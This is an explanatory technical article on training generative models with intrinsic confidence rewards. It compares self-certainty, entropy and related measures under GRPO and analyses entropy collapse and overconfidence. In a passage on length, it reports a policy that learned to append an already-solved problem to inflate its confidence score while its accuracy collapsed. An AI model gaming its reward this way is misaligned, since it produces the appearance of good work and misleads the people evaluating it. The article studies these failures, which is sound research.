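# Overconfidence and Entropy Collapse When a Generative Model Is Rewarded for Its Own Certainty

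## Training a generative model on its own confidence

Reinforcement learning repeatedly scores a generative model's outputs and updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score usually comes from outside the model, such as from human raters, an answer key or software tests. In 2025 several research groups instead computed the score from the model's own output probabilities, so that an output receives a higher reward if the model was more certain while generating it. Such a score is an intrinsic confidence reward.

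### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text generated so far. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A sampling routine draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

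The network first learns these probabilities in pretraining, from a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), explains that pretraining raises the average log-probability of each next token in that text, with every token counting equally. The probabilities therefore start out as estimates of how writing tends to continue. They don't necessarily track truth, and this causes much of the trouble with confidence rewards.

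Some image models work in the same way. *AR-RAG* (2025) describes the process for one of them, Janus-Pro. An encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector and replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors. The index of that entry is the image token. To make a new picture, the model predicts one index after another from the prompt, and a decoder turns the indices into pixels. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a codebook of 16,384 entries and images of 384 by 384 pixels, which the encoder shrinks by a factor of 16 along each side. That makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 tokens per image, each with its own distribution over 16,384 possibilities. Any measure of certainty for text tokens therefore applies to image tokens with the same formula. Diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise, have no such tokens and need a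 different measure.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over the vocabulary,

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally probable, which is the uniform distribution.

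Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ).

The KL divergence KL(p || q) is zero only if p and q are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. Forward KL means KL(fixed distribution || model), and backward KL means KL(model || fixed distribution). The table gives both for a four-token vocabulary, using a uniform fixed distribution and natural logarithms.

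| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Backward KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.219 | 2.075 |

In every row, the entropy and the backward KL from the uniform distribution add up to 1.386, the logarithm of four, so backward KL adds no information beyond the entropy. Forward KL is a different quantity, and it grows almost fivefold between the second and third rows, while backward KL nearly triples.

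A model's entropy over complete outputs equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled output. Training that lowers token entropies therefore also narrows the range of whole answers or images.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

In reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. The aim is to raise the expected reward r(x, y). Drawing a token is a discrete step, so the trainer cannot differentiate through the sampled output. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity:

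∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

It follows from writing the expectation as the sum Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), treating r as a given number, and replacing ∇π with π ∇ log π. In practice, the trainer samples some outputs and shifts the parameters to make each output more probable in proportion to its reward. Pretraining has the same form with a weight of one on every token, so Wang and colleagues can put both under a single formula.

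Raw rewards make for a noisy estimate. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of that sum is zero. A good baseline also reduces the noise. What is left after the subtraction is the advantage, a measure of how much better an output did than expected. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which takes the baseline from other samples for the same prompt. One update goes like this:

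1. The current policy generates a group of outputs for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A reward function gives each output i a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r). Every token in output i gets this same advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Since the policy may change while it is still learning from the same samples, the algorithm multiplies each advantage by a ratio: the token's probability now, over its probability when the sample was drawn. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around one in the direction that the advantage favours, clipping stops that token from contributing, and one batch cannot move the policy very far.
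5. The objective subtracts a penalty, β times KL(policy || reference model), where the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model.

Suppose four outputs score 3, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 give exactly the same advantages. The division removes the absolute size of the differences, and a trivial gap in confidence can push the policy as hard as a large one. (Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, to keep the division numerically stable.)

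This matters more when the reward is for confidence than when it is for correctness. If a right answer scores one and a wrong answer scores zero, a group of all-correct answers produces no advantage, since every score equals the mean. Confidence scores are real numbers and rarely tie, so a confidence reward keeps updating the model even on prompts it already answers correctly every time.

The KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimization, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Wang and colleagues point out that KL(policy || reference) grows without limit if the policy puts probability on outputs to which the reference model gives none, so the penalty discourages gibberish and other degenerate text. The coefficient β, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, sets the penalty's strength. Some methods, including *AgentMath*, omit the penalty to give the policy more room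 to explore. Omitting it is easier to defend when the reward comes from an external check on the answer. When the reward is confidence, the penalty may be the only part of the objective that uses information from outside the current policy.

### Why researchers wanted a reward without labels

Both established sources of reward require a lot of human work. Training on human feedback needs many human comparisons, and the reward model fitted to them can inherit the raters' biases. Training on verifiable rewards replaces the raters with an automatic check, but somebody still has to supply the reference solutions or test suites, and many tasks have neither. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds the longer-term concern that models may come to produce work that people cannot easily evaluate.

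The problem is worse in image generation, because there is no correct answer to check an image against. The usual substitutes are reward models fitted to human preferences and specialized scorers such as object detectors, but Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025) argue in *IRIS* that each tends to improve only what it measures. Using the model's own probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them to generate the image.

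### From unlabelled data to label-free rewards

Training models toward certainty predates large language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They maximized the log-likelihood of the labels minus λ times the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled examples. Lowering that entropy tends to place the boundary between classes where data are sparse, which is the right place if the classes form separate clusters. Unlabelled examples carry much less information when the classes overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio stated the separation as an assumption and kept λ adjustable so that practitioners could shrink the entropy term where the assumption failed.

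*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained image classifier without labels. It runs the classifier on test images that differ from its training data and updates it batch by batch to lower the entropy of its predictions. The paper justifies this objective by observing that "more confident predictions are all-in-all more correct". It also notes that minimizing entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class already ranked most likely. To guard against this, Tent optimizes parameters shared across a whole batch, and for stability it adjusts less than 1% of the network's parameters. Many methods have built on Tent, and the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that entropy minimization can accumulate errors as adaptation proceeds.

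The language-model versions appeared in the spring of 2025. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and trains the model to lower the entropy over these groups. It filters out questions with very high or very low entropy, partly because a model could otherwise raise its reward by settling on a common wrong answer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses negative entropy as the only reward in one method and fine-tunes the model to lower token entropy directly in another. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also rewards negative entropy and names Tent as the closest earlier work.

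Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is GRPO with the external score in step 2 replaced by self-certainty, an average forward KL divergence from the uniform distribution. By default, it samples seven answers per problem and sets β to 0.005. Related methods reward an answer for matching the majority of the model's own samples.

The safeguards have weakened over time. Grandvalet and Bengio kept true labels in the objective, and Tent updated only a small part of the network. A language model trained on its own confidence has neither safeguard and relies on a KL penalty, if its designers keep one.

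### The assumption about confidence

All methods that reward certainty assume that a model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) split this assumption into two conditions in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The starting model must already give useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. The first condition is necessary because training provides no information about which answers are correct.

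Zhao and colleagues motivate their reward partly by the finding that language models are less confident on unfamiliar or difficult problems. That finding compares different prompts, but GRPO subtracts the mean reward across answers to the same prompt, which removes whatever those answers have in common. For training to work, the more confident answers to the same question must be right more often. Better support for this comes from earlier work, also cited by Zhao and colleagues, that used self-certainty to pick good answers out of several candidates.

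This correlation also has to persist throughout training. An ordinary reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, but here the policy produces both the outputs and their scores. Each update changes both, so a correlation measured before training may not hold after a few hundred updates.

IRIS rewards uncertainty in image generation, where no output is simply correct. Chen and colleagues reject the corresponding assumption that more certain images are better.

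### Curiosity and certainty about the world

"Intrinsic reward" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it mostly refers to rewards for curiosity. An agent in a maze or a video game gets a bonus for reaching states that are unfamiliar or that it predicts badly, so that it keeps exploring when the task itself gives no reward. Yang and colleagues note that this can have the opposite effect to rewarding confidence, since rewarding novelty makes behaviour more varied and rewarding confidence makes it less so.

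Other work rewards certainty about an outside world. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents that see only part of their surroundings and estimate the rest probabilistically. The reward favours low entropy in the agent's estimated states over time. To earn it, an agent has to look for moving objects and then stop them from moving. Simpler versions of the objective, which only minimize surprise in what the agent observes, have a well-known loophole called the "dark room", where the agent can sit in a place where nothing happens. Rhinehart's agents receive observations that can correct a wrong estimate, but a language model answering a fixed prompt receives none, and its next-token distribution can sharpen around a false answer as easily as around a true one.

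Training on confidence fails in two main ways. In entropy collapse, the policy's entropy falls so far that its samples for a prompt become nearly identical. In overconfidence, the policy gives its outputs or answers a higher probability than the rate at which they are correct.

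## What the confidence measures reward, and what the direction of KL changes

Papers on rewarding a model for its certainty use at least five formulas to measure it. All five tend to rise as the model's next-token distributions become more peaked, but they can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. GRPO updates the model based on comparisons between answers, so the choice of formula can reverse an update.

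### Five formulas

Let y be an answer of T tokens, V the vocabulary size, and pₜ the model's distribution for token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

| Measure | Formula | Probabilities it uses at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/T) Σₜ [ log V + (1/V) Σᵥ log pₜ(v) ] | Every token's, with equal weight |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) | Every token's, weighted by probability |
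| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | The sampled token's |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | The sampled token's |
| Top-two gap | (1/T) Σₜ [ pₜ(likeliest) − pₜ(second likeliest) ] | The two highest |

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced self-certainty as a way to pick one answer out of several, and Intuitor later used it as a reward. The formula in the table is the expanded form of KL(uniform || pₜ), averaged over tokens. The log V term is constant, so dropping it doesn't change any ranking.

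Average log-probability is often, confusingly, called "trajectory-level entropy". Its formula contains no entropy, but it is a noisy, one-sample estimate of the negative token entropy, because the expected value of log pₜ(yₜ) is −H(pₜ) when yₜ is drawn at random from pₜ. Agarwal and colleagues used the plain sum of log-probabilities. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a comparison of several of these rewards, divides the sum by the answer's length, so results reported for "trajectory-level entropy" in two papers can come from different rewards. Perplexity, a standard score for language models, is the exponential of minus the average log-probability and carries the same information.

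Sequence probability ranks answers in the same order as the sum of their token log-probabilities, but the gaps between scores are very different. If two long answers have log-probabilities of −150 and −155, the first is about 148 times as probable as the second. In a group of such answers, the most probable one receives nearly all the positive advantage.

The top-two gap also has more than one version. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages it over the whole response, while *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that covers only the final answer.

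Jin and colleagues point out that self-certainty, token entropy and the top-two gap depend only on the distribution at each step, not on the token sampled from it. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.97 and the sampler draws another with probability 0.01. The log-probability at that step is −4.6 instead of −0.03, but the entropy and self-certainty are the same for either word. An unlikely word lowers confidence by these measures only if it makes the model less certain about the text that follows.

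### The two directions written out

For a single next-token distribution p and the uniform distribution U, the divergences are

KL(p || U) = Σ p(v) log( V p(v) ) = log V − H(p),

KL(U || p) = Σ (1/V) log( 1 / (V p(v)) ) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v).

Backward KL lies between zero and log V, and rewarding it is the same as rewarding negative entropy. Forward KL, which is self-certainty at one step, has no upper limit, because the logarithm of any token's probability goes to minus infinity as that probability goes to zero. This holds even if the token had no realistic chance of appearing.

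He and colleagues write most confidence rewards in terms of a cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) log p(v), where q is an "anchor" distribution that sets the weights. If q equals p, the cross-entropy is the entropy. If q puts all its weight on the sampled token, the cross-entropy is that token's negative log-probability. Both of these rewards rise as the cross-entropy falls. Self-certainty uses a uniform q and rises as the cross-entropy rises. So negative entropy is high when the tokens the model is likely to choose have high probability, whereas self-certainty is high when the average vocabulary entry, which is irrelevant to the text in most contexts, has very low probability.

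In practice, self-certainty far exceeds the maximum possible backward KL, which is log V, or about 11.9 for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, as in Qwen models. When Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-based model on four confidence rewards, self-certainty rose from about 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2. A self-certainty of 23.8 implies that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 36.2 implies a mean of around 10⁻²¹. Much of the score therefore comes from differences between probabilities so small that no practical amount of sampling would reveal them.

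The same point has a simple form in terms of logits, the raw scores z(v) that the network computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Since log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ exp z(u),

KL(U || p) = log Σ exp z(u) − mean(z) − log V.

When one token dominates, the first term is close to the highest logit, so self-certainty is roughly the gap between the highest logit and the average logit, minus a constant. Doubling all the logits roughly doubles this gap, no matter how peaked the distribution already is. Entropy, by contrast, can hardly fall further once it is near zero.

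Three published formulas for these rewards contain sign errors, so it is safer to derive the signs before implementing them. Jin and colleagues reverse the sign of their expansion of KL(U || p). He and colleagues add log V in a summary table where they should subtract it, although their later derivation is correct. Zhao and colleagues give a positive entropy reward for a comparison experiment when they mean it to be negative. The log V error is harmless because it shifts every score equally, but copying either of the other two formulas into code would reverse the training.

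### An example with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens. In distribution A, one token has a probability of 0.97 and the rest have 0.01 each. In distribution B, two tokens have almost exactly 0.5 each and the other two have 10⁻⁶ each. Distribution C is like B, except that the two rare tokens have a probability of 10⁻¹² each.

| Distribution | Entropy | Backward KL | Self-certainty (forward KL) | Top-two gap | Chance that two draws differ |
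|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.168 | 1.219 | 2.08 | 0.96 | 6% |
| B | 0.693 | 0.693 | 5.87 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0.693 | 0.693 | 12.78 | 0 | 50% |

State A is much more certain than state B by entropy, but much less certain by self-certainty. The top-two gap also ranks A as more certain. This matches the ordinary sense of the word, since a model in state A nearly always gives the same token, while a model in state B is equally likely to give either of two tokens.

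The two rare tokens in B add 6.21 to its self-certainty but less than 0.00003 to its entropy. The two likely tokens subtract 0.35 from its self-certainty. Self-certainty more than doubles from B to C, even though a person could not observe any difference in the model's output.

In this example, self-certainty measures how firmly the model has ruled tokens out. That is a reasonable definition of confidence, and sometimes it may be better than one based on token entropy. A writer choosing between "big" and "large" is not really unsure of anything, but the token entropy is high at that point. However, the model can be evenly split between "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 14" with exactly the same distribution of probabilities, and self-certainty scores that highly too.

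### What each measure does to rare tokens

If a trainer differentiates one of these measures directly, the update to each logit follows from the softmax rule ∂p(u)/∂z(v) = p(u) (1[u = v] − p(v)), where 1[u = v] is 1 if u and v are the same token and 0 otherwise.

For self-certainty, the derivative of log Σ exp z(u) with respect to z(v) is p(v), and the derivative of mean(z) is 1/V. So

∂ KL(U || p) / ∂z(v) = p(v) − 1/V.

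For negative entropy, the product rule gives Σ (log p(u) + 1) ∂p(u)/∂z(v). Substituting the softmax rule turns this into p(v) (log p(v) + 1) − p(v) (1 − H), and therefore

∂(−H) / ∂z(v) = p(v) ( log p(v) + H ).

The table gives the values for A and B. A positive number means that raising the measure raises that token's logit.

| Token | Probability | Gradient of self-certainty | Gradient of negative entropy |
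|---|---|---|---|
| A, likeliest | 0.97 | +0.72 | +0.133 |
| A, each of the others | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.044 |
| B, each likely token | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.000013 |
| B, each rare token | 0.000001 | −0.25 | −0.000013 |

Raising self-certainty pushes every very rare token down with a force close to 1/V, however rare the token is. This force is tiny for one token in a vocabulary of 150,000, but over the whole vocabulary the pushes can add up to nearly one. Every token with a probability above 1/V goes up, including runners-up. Raising negative entropy has almost no effect on rare tokens, because the factor p(v) shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. It moves probability among tokens that are already plausible, and only those with a probability above e^(−H) gain. At an entropy of 1 nat, that threshold is 0.37, so at most two tokens can gain.

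Suppose two tokens in a large vocabulary have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with almost nothing left for the rest. An update that rewards self-certainty raises their logits by 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. An update that rewards negative entropy raises the more likely token's logit by about 0.10 and lowers the other's by the same amount. Both updates widen the gap between the two logits.

If training rewards uncertainty instead, the gradients change sign. Lowering self-certainty pushes up the logit of every rare token with a gradient of about 1/V, even if the token makes no sense in context. Raising entropy mostly evens out the probabilities of tokens that are already fairly likely, and it barely raises a token whose probability is 10⁻¹⁶.

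Some methods do differentiate the measure. One is the entropy fine-tuning of Agarwal and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues describe as running on text the model has generated itself. When Zhao and colleagues optimized self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then the model collapsed, while GRPO with the same reward stayed stable in their comparison. Chen and colleagues directly minimized self-certainty in an image model, and within hundreds of steps the images were meaningless. Their explanation is that completely random tokens have the lowest possible self-certainty, so minimizing it directly pushes the model toward noise. The gradient is consistent with this, since it reaches zero only when every token has a probability of exactly 1/V.

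### GRPO uses the measure only as a score

A confidence reward depends on the model's parameters θ, which an external reward does not. The exact gradient of its expected value therefore has two parts:

∇E[ r_θ(y) ] = E[ r_θ(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇ r_θ(y) ].

The logit gradients in the previous section come from the last term, which GRPO drops because it computes r for each sampled answer and treats it as a fixed number. The remaining term acts on the logits in the same way for any reward. If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, an advantage of A moves the sampled token's logit by A (1 − p(v)) and every other token's logit by −A p(v). The logit of an unsampled token with probability 10⁻¹⁶ therefore moves by only about 10⁻¹⁶ times A. Low-probability tokens can determine much of the self-certainty score, but the update barely changes their logits directly.

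(Total log-probability is a special case. The expected value of ∇ log π is zero, so the term that GRPO drops would have vanished anyway. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, clipping and penalty, rewarding the plain sum of log-probabilities through a policy gradient is exactly the same as minimizing the entropy over whole answers.)

The direction of KL therefore matters in GRPO because it changes the order and spacing of the scores in a group. Suppose the model writes two answers to one prompt, and its next-token distributions are mostly like A in one answer and mostly like B in the other. In a group of two, the standardized advantages are always +1 and −1. Self-certainty gives +1 to the answer full of coin flips and negative entropy gives it −1, so the two rewards produce equal and opposite updates from the same samples.

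The advantages also depend on how the scores in a group are spaced. Negative entropy can't exceed zero, so when a group is already confident, no answer can score far above the rest. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so a few extreme positions can raise one answer's score far above the others. If four answers have self-certainties of 2, 2, 2 and 10, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73.

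A more probable answer does not always get a higher confidence score. He et al. note this about self-certainty and exclude that measure from their proof sketch that confidence rewards concentrate probability on outputs the model already favours. They don't exclude token entropy, although it seems to have the same problem. Two answers that differ only in their last token have the same next-token distributions, so they get the same entropy score and the same self-certainty, even if one final token is a thousand times as probable as the other. Only the measures based on the sampled token's probability score the two answers differently.

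Chen and colleagues suggest that using the measure as a score makes training safer because the policy generates all the candidates. GRPO can then only choose the most extreme of several outputs the model already produces, which keeps it away from pure noise. The argument is plausible for any single update but weaker over many, because each update changes the policy that generates the next candidates.

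### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Researchers have described the two directions of KL in opposite ways. The first version of the Intuitor paper called self-certainty mode-seeking and entropy mode-covering. In the later version, Zhao and colleagues drop both labels and note only that the model's prediction is the second argument of the divergence. Chen and colleagues reverse the original labels, saying that forward KL encourages mode-covering, while entropy is mode-seeking and favours a single high-probability output.

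The labels come from a different problem, that of fitting a simple model to a fixed target with several peaks, or modes, by minimizing a divergence. Suppose the target is T = (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49) and the model can only be flat or have one peak.

| Model | Forward KL, with T as the fixed distribution | Backward KL, with T as the fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.595 | 1.273 |
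| One peak: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.572 | 0.623 |

Forward KL is lower for the flat model. It averages over the target, so it is large when the model gives little probability to even one peak, and the model that minimizes it covers both. Backward KL averages over the model, so it is large when the model puts probability where the target has almost none. Minimizing it therefore produces a model concentrated on one peak.

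Confidence rewards differ from this problem in two ways. Their fixed distribution is uniform, so it has no peaks to cover or seek, and minimizing either divergence leads to the uniform distribution. Intuitor also maximizes the divergence, whereas the standard labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe only the results of minimizing it.

The measures can still be compared by whether training that raises them favours a single token. Backward KL reaches its maximum, log V, only when one token has all the probability. Forward KL can exceed any given value while two tokens remain tied at almost 0.5, as long as the others are unlikely enough. By this comparison, the first Intuitor labels were the wrong way round, because self-certainty, the forward KL, can stay high while several tokens remain likely.

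Chen and colleagues lower the divergence, and forward KL is large when any token has a probability near zero, so their use of "mode-covering" for it is closer to the standard sense. But their description of entropy fits only training that reduces entropy. In their setting, as their appendix states, the backward version increases entropy, which spreads probability out. They found that the forward version gave better images, but the labels can't explain why. A more promising explanation is that the formulas give different weight to very unlikely tokens.

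### Choosing among samples

The best evidence that self-certainty carries information about correctness comes from best-of-N selection, in which a model with fixed parameters answers a question N times and a rule picks one of the answers. Like GRPO, this method compares answers to the same question.

Kang and colleagues generated 64 answers per question with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after the model. They picked the most confident of the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers according to several measures, including perplexity, entropy and self-certainty. Only self-certainty kept improving in accuracy with 32 and 64 answers, while the other measures levelled off or declined after 16. All the measures scored the same samples, so they must have chosen different answers. The difference between the two KL directions is therefore visible in real text as well as in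 a four-token example.

Self-certainty was still a weaker guide than counting votes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same model gave these results:

| Rule for choosing an answer | Accuracy with 8 samples | Accuracy with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First sample with a readable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Most common answer | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Votes weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |
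| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |

Kang and colleagues weight the vote by ranking the N samples by self-certainty and giving the sample at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. The table uses p = 1.2. With p = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and with a very large p only the top sample counts. With 64 samples, the gain over an ordinary vote is 0.7 percentage points, so most of the useful information was already in the ordinary vote.

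Picking the single most confident sample beats taking the first one by 7.6 points, so self-certainty does correlate with correctness among answers to the same question. But choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty across its samples does worse than not selecting at all, and gets worse with more samples. An answer that appears once with an unusually high score beats a common answer with a more moderate average, and a larger set contains more of these outliers. Kang and colleagues warn of samples with spuriously high confidence. A policy trained on self-certainty will also keep finding those samples and make them more common.

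Voting may not work for code, because programs that solve the same task are rarely identical and there may be no most common answer. For both the Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, choosing by self-certainty did better on a code-generation benchmark than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

### Length

Kang and colleagues also argue that self-certainty is less biased by length than the other measures. They plotted each measure against response length in characters, for the same Llama model and the 64 answers per question on LiveBench-Math. Longer responses had higher confidence on every measure except self-certainty, which was largely unrelated to length. They conclude that a model can't manipulate self-certainty by writing longer but meaningless reasoning.

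On harder MATH problems, perplexity favoured responses that contained no usable answer, many of which were repetitive or too long. Self-certainty gave these responses low scores. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it scores as confident on any measure based on the probability of the sampled token.

The conclusion about manipulation goes further than the evidence, mainly because nobody had trained the model to raise its score. The plots also cover only one model on one benchmark, and they mix questions of different difficulty, which affects both length and confidence. Kang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, so the sampler drew only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They cite earlier work in which perplexity fell with length under low top-p settings, so some of the bias in the other measures may come from the sampler.

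The formula gives no protection either, because self-certainty is an average over tokens, and adding tokens with above-average scores raises it. If a response of 100 tokens averages 20 and the model appends 100 tokens that average 30, the overall average rises to 25. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty, and after about 100 updates the policy had learned to do almost exactly this. It appended an extra problem, already solved, to its answers. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. In Jin and colleagues' runs, training on any of the four confidence rewards, including self-certainty, shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Training on a measure that was unrelated to length beforehand can evidently make responses either longer or shorter.

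For the other measures, papers disagree about whether the bias favours long or short responses. Kang and colleagues found that entropy and perplexity favour long responses, but Chen and colleagues cite that work as evidence of a bias against long ones. Much of the confusion probably comes from whether the measure is a sum or an average. Every token's log-probability is at most zero, so a sum of log-probabilities falls with each extra token and favours short answers. An average has no such penalty and rises when the model adds predictable text. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the raw sum, its responses rapidly became shorter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the average learned to write longer responses, and training became unstable.

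The same distinction affects the reward formula in Chen and colleagues' paper, which sums negative self-certainty over all tokens without dividing by their number. Each term is zero or less, so a longer text description before the image should lower the reward. But in their published examples, descriptions grow longer during training, which suggests that either their code takes an average or some other effect outweighs the penalty.

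Kang and colleagues leave open whether an average is the right way to combine token scores. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries an alternative after finding that self-certainty becomes more dispersed within responses. It sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and averages only those in a chosen band of the ranking. Its full method compares responses on several bands and combines the results by voting, so a response needs votes from more than one band to earn a reward.

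## How rewarding certainty narrows the output distribution

An update that makes an output more probable can also raise that output's confidence score, and the next update then makes the output more probable still. The speed and end point of this loop depend on the reward formula, the KL penalty's reference model, and how the trainer computes the gradient.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

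Training with a KL penalty maximizes the expected reward minus β KL(π || reference model). If the reward r(y) is fixed and the policy can take any form, the solution for a given prompt is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π || π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

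Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

Training therefore multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and on β. A smaller β gives a larger factor. Outputs with zero probability under the reference model stay at zero, so training can only redistribute probability among outputs the model could already produce.

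### A majority vote as the reward

He and colleagues apply this formula to a majority-vote reward, which is one for an output whose answer matches the most common answer in the group and zero otherwise. The exponential then has only two values, e^(1/β) and 1. If p is the total probability of outputs that end in the majority answer, its new value is

p* = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p ).

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). The optimized policy then becomes both the sampler and the reference for the next round, and the odds grow by the same factor again. With β = 1, a majority answer with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether it is right or wrong.

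Measuring the penalty against a frozen copy of the starting model would stop this repetition. As long as the majority answer stays the same, every exact update then has the same solution, and the share stays at 0.64. But the frozen reference gives little protection when β is far below one, as it usually is. At the value in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04, a single update multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^25, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. An answer that starts with a share of 0.40 ends with all but about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the probability.

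The same distinction matters when the reward is the log-probability of the whole output. With this reward, every exact update raises the starting distribution to some power and rescales it. For example, a power of 2 turns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.69 and 0.31. The table shows how the power changes when β = 0.5.

| Model that supplies the reward | Model the penalty refers to | Power after one, two and three updates |
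|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 3, 3, 3 |
| Current policy | Starting model | 3, 7, 15 |
| Current policy | Current policy | 3, 9, 27 |

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses the arrangement in the top row, where the power is always 1 + 1/β. In the middle row, the power settles at β/(β − 1) if β is greater than one, and otherwise grows without limit. In the bottom row, it grows without limit for any β. When the power grows without limit, the single most probable output eventually has all the probability.

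### How fast the majority share grows

In He et al.'s Theorem 1, each training round samples a group of answers from the current policy, finds the most common one and makes one update. If the most common answer never changes and its share increases in every round, that share converges to one geometrically, at a rate of e^(−1/β). In the limit, the policy is the starting distribution restricted to outputs that end in the original majority answer, so different ways of reaching that answer keep their relative probabilities.

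A steady increase isn't enough to prove this. A share that closes half the distance to 0.5 in every round, going from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, keeps increasing but never gets past 0.5.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers a fraction η of the distance from the current share to the exact optimum and that η never falls below some positive minimum. Once the remaining error, 1 − p, is small, each round multiplies it by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). This equals e^(−1/β) only if η = 1, meaning every round solves the regularized problem exactly. With β = 1, a round removes about 6% of the error if η = 0.1, compared with 63% if η = 1.

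The proof also reverses an inequality. It uses the final rate as a bound on every earlier round, but progress is slower when the share is low. With β = 1, an exact update from a share of 0.40 leaves 59% of the error, not the 37% given by the bound. The inequality is easy to fix because the share never falls, so the rate at the starting share can serve as the bound.

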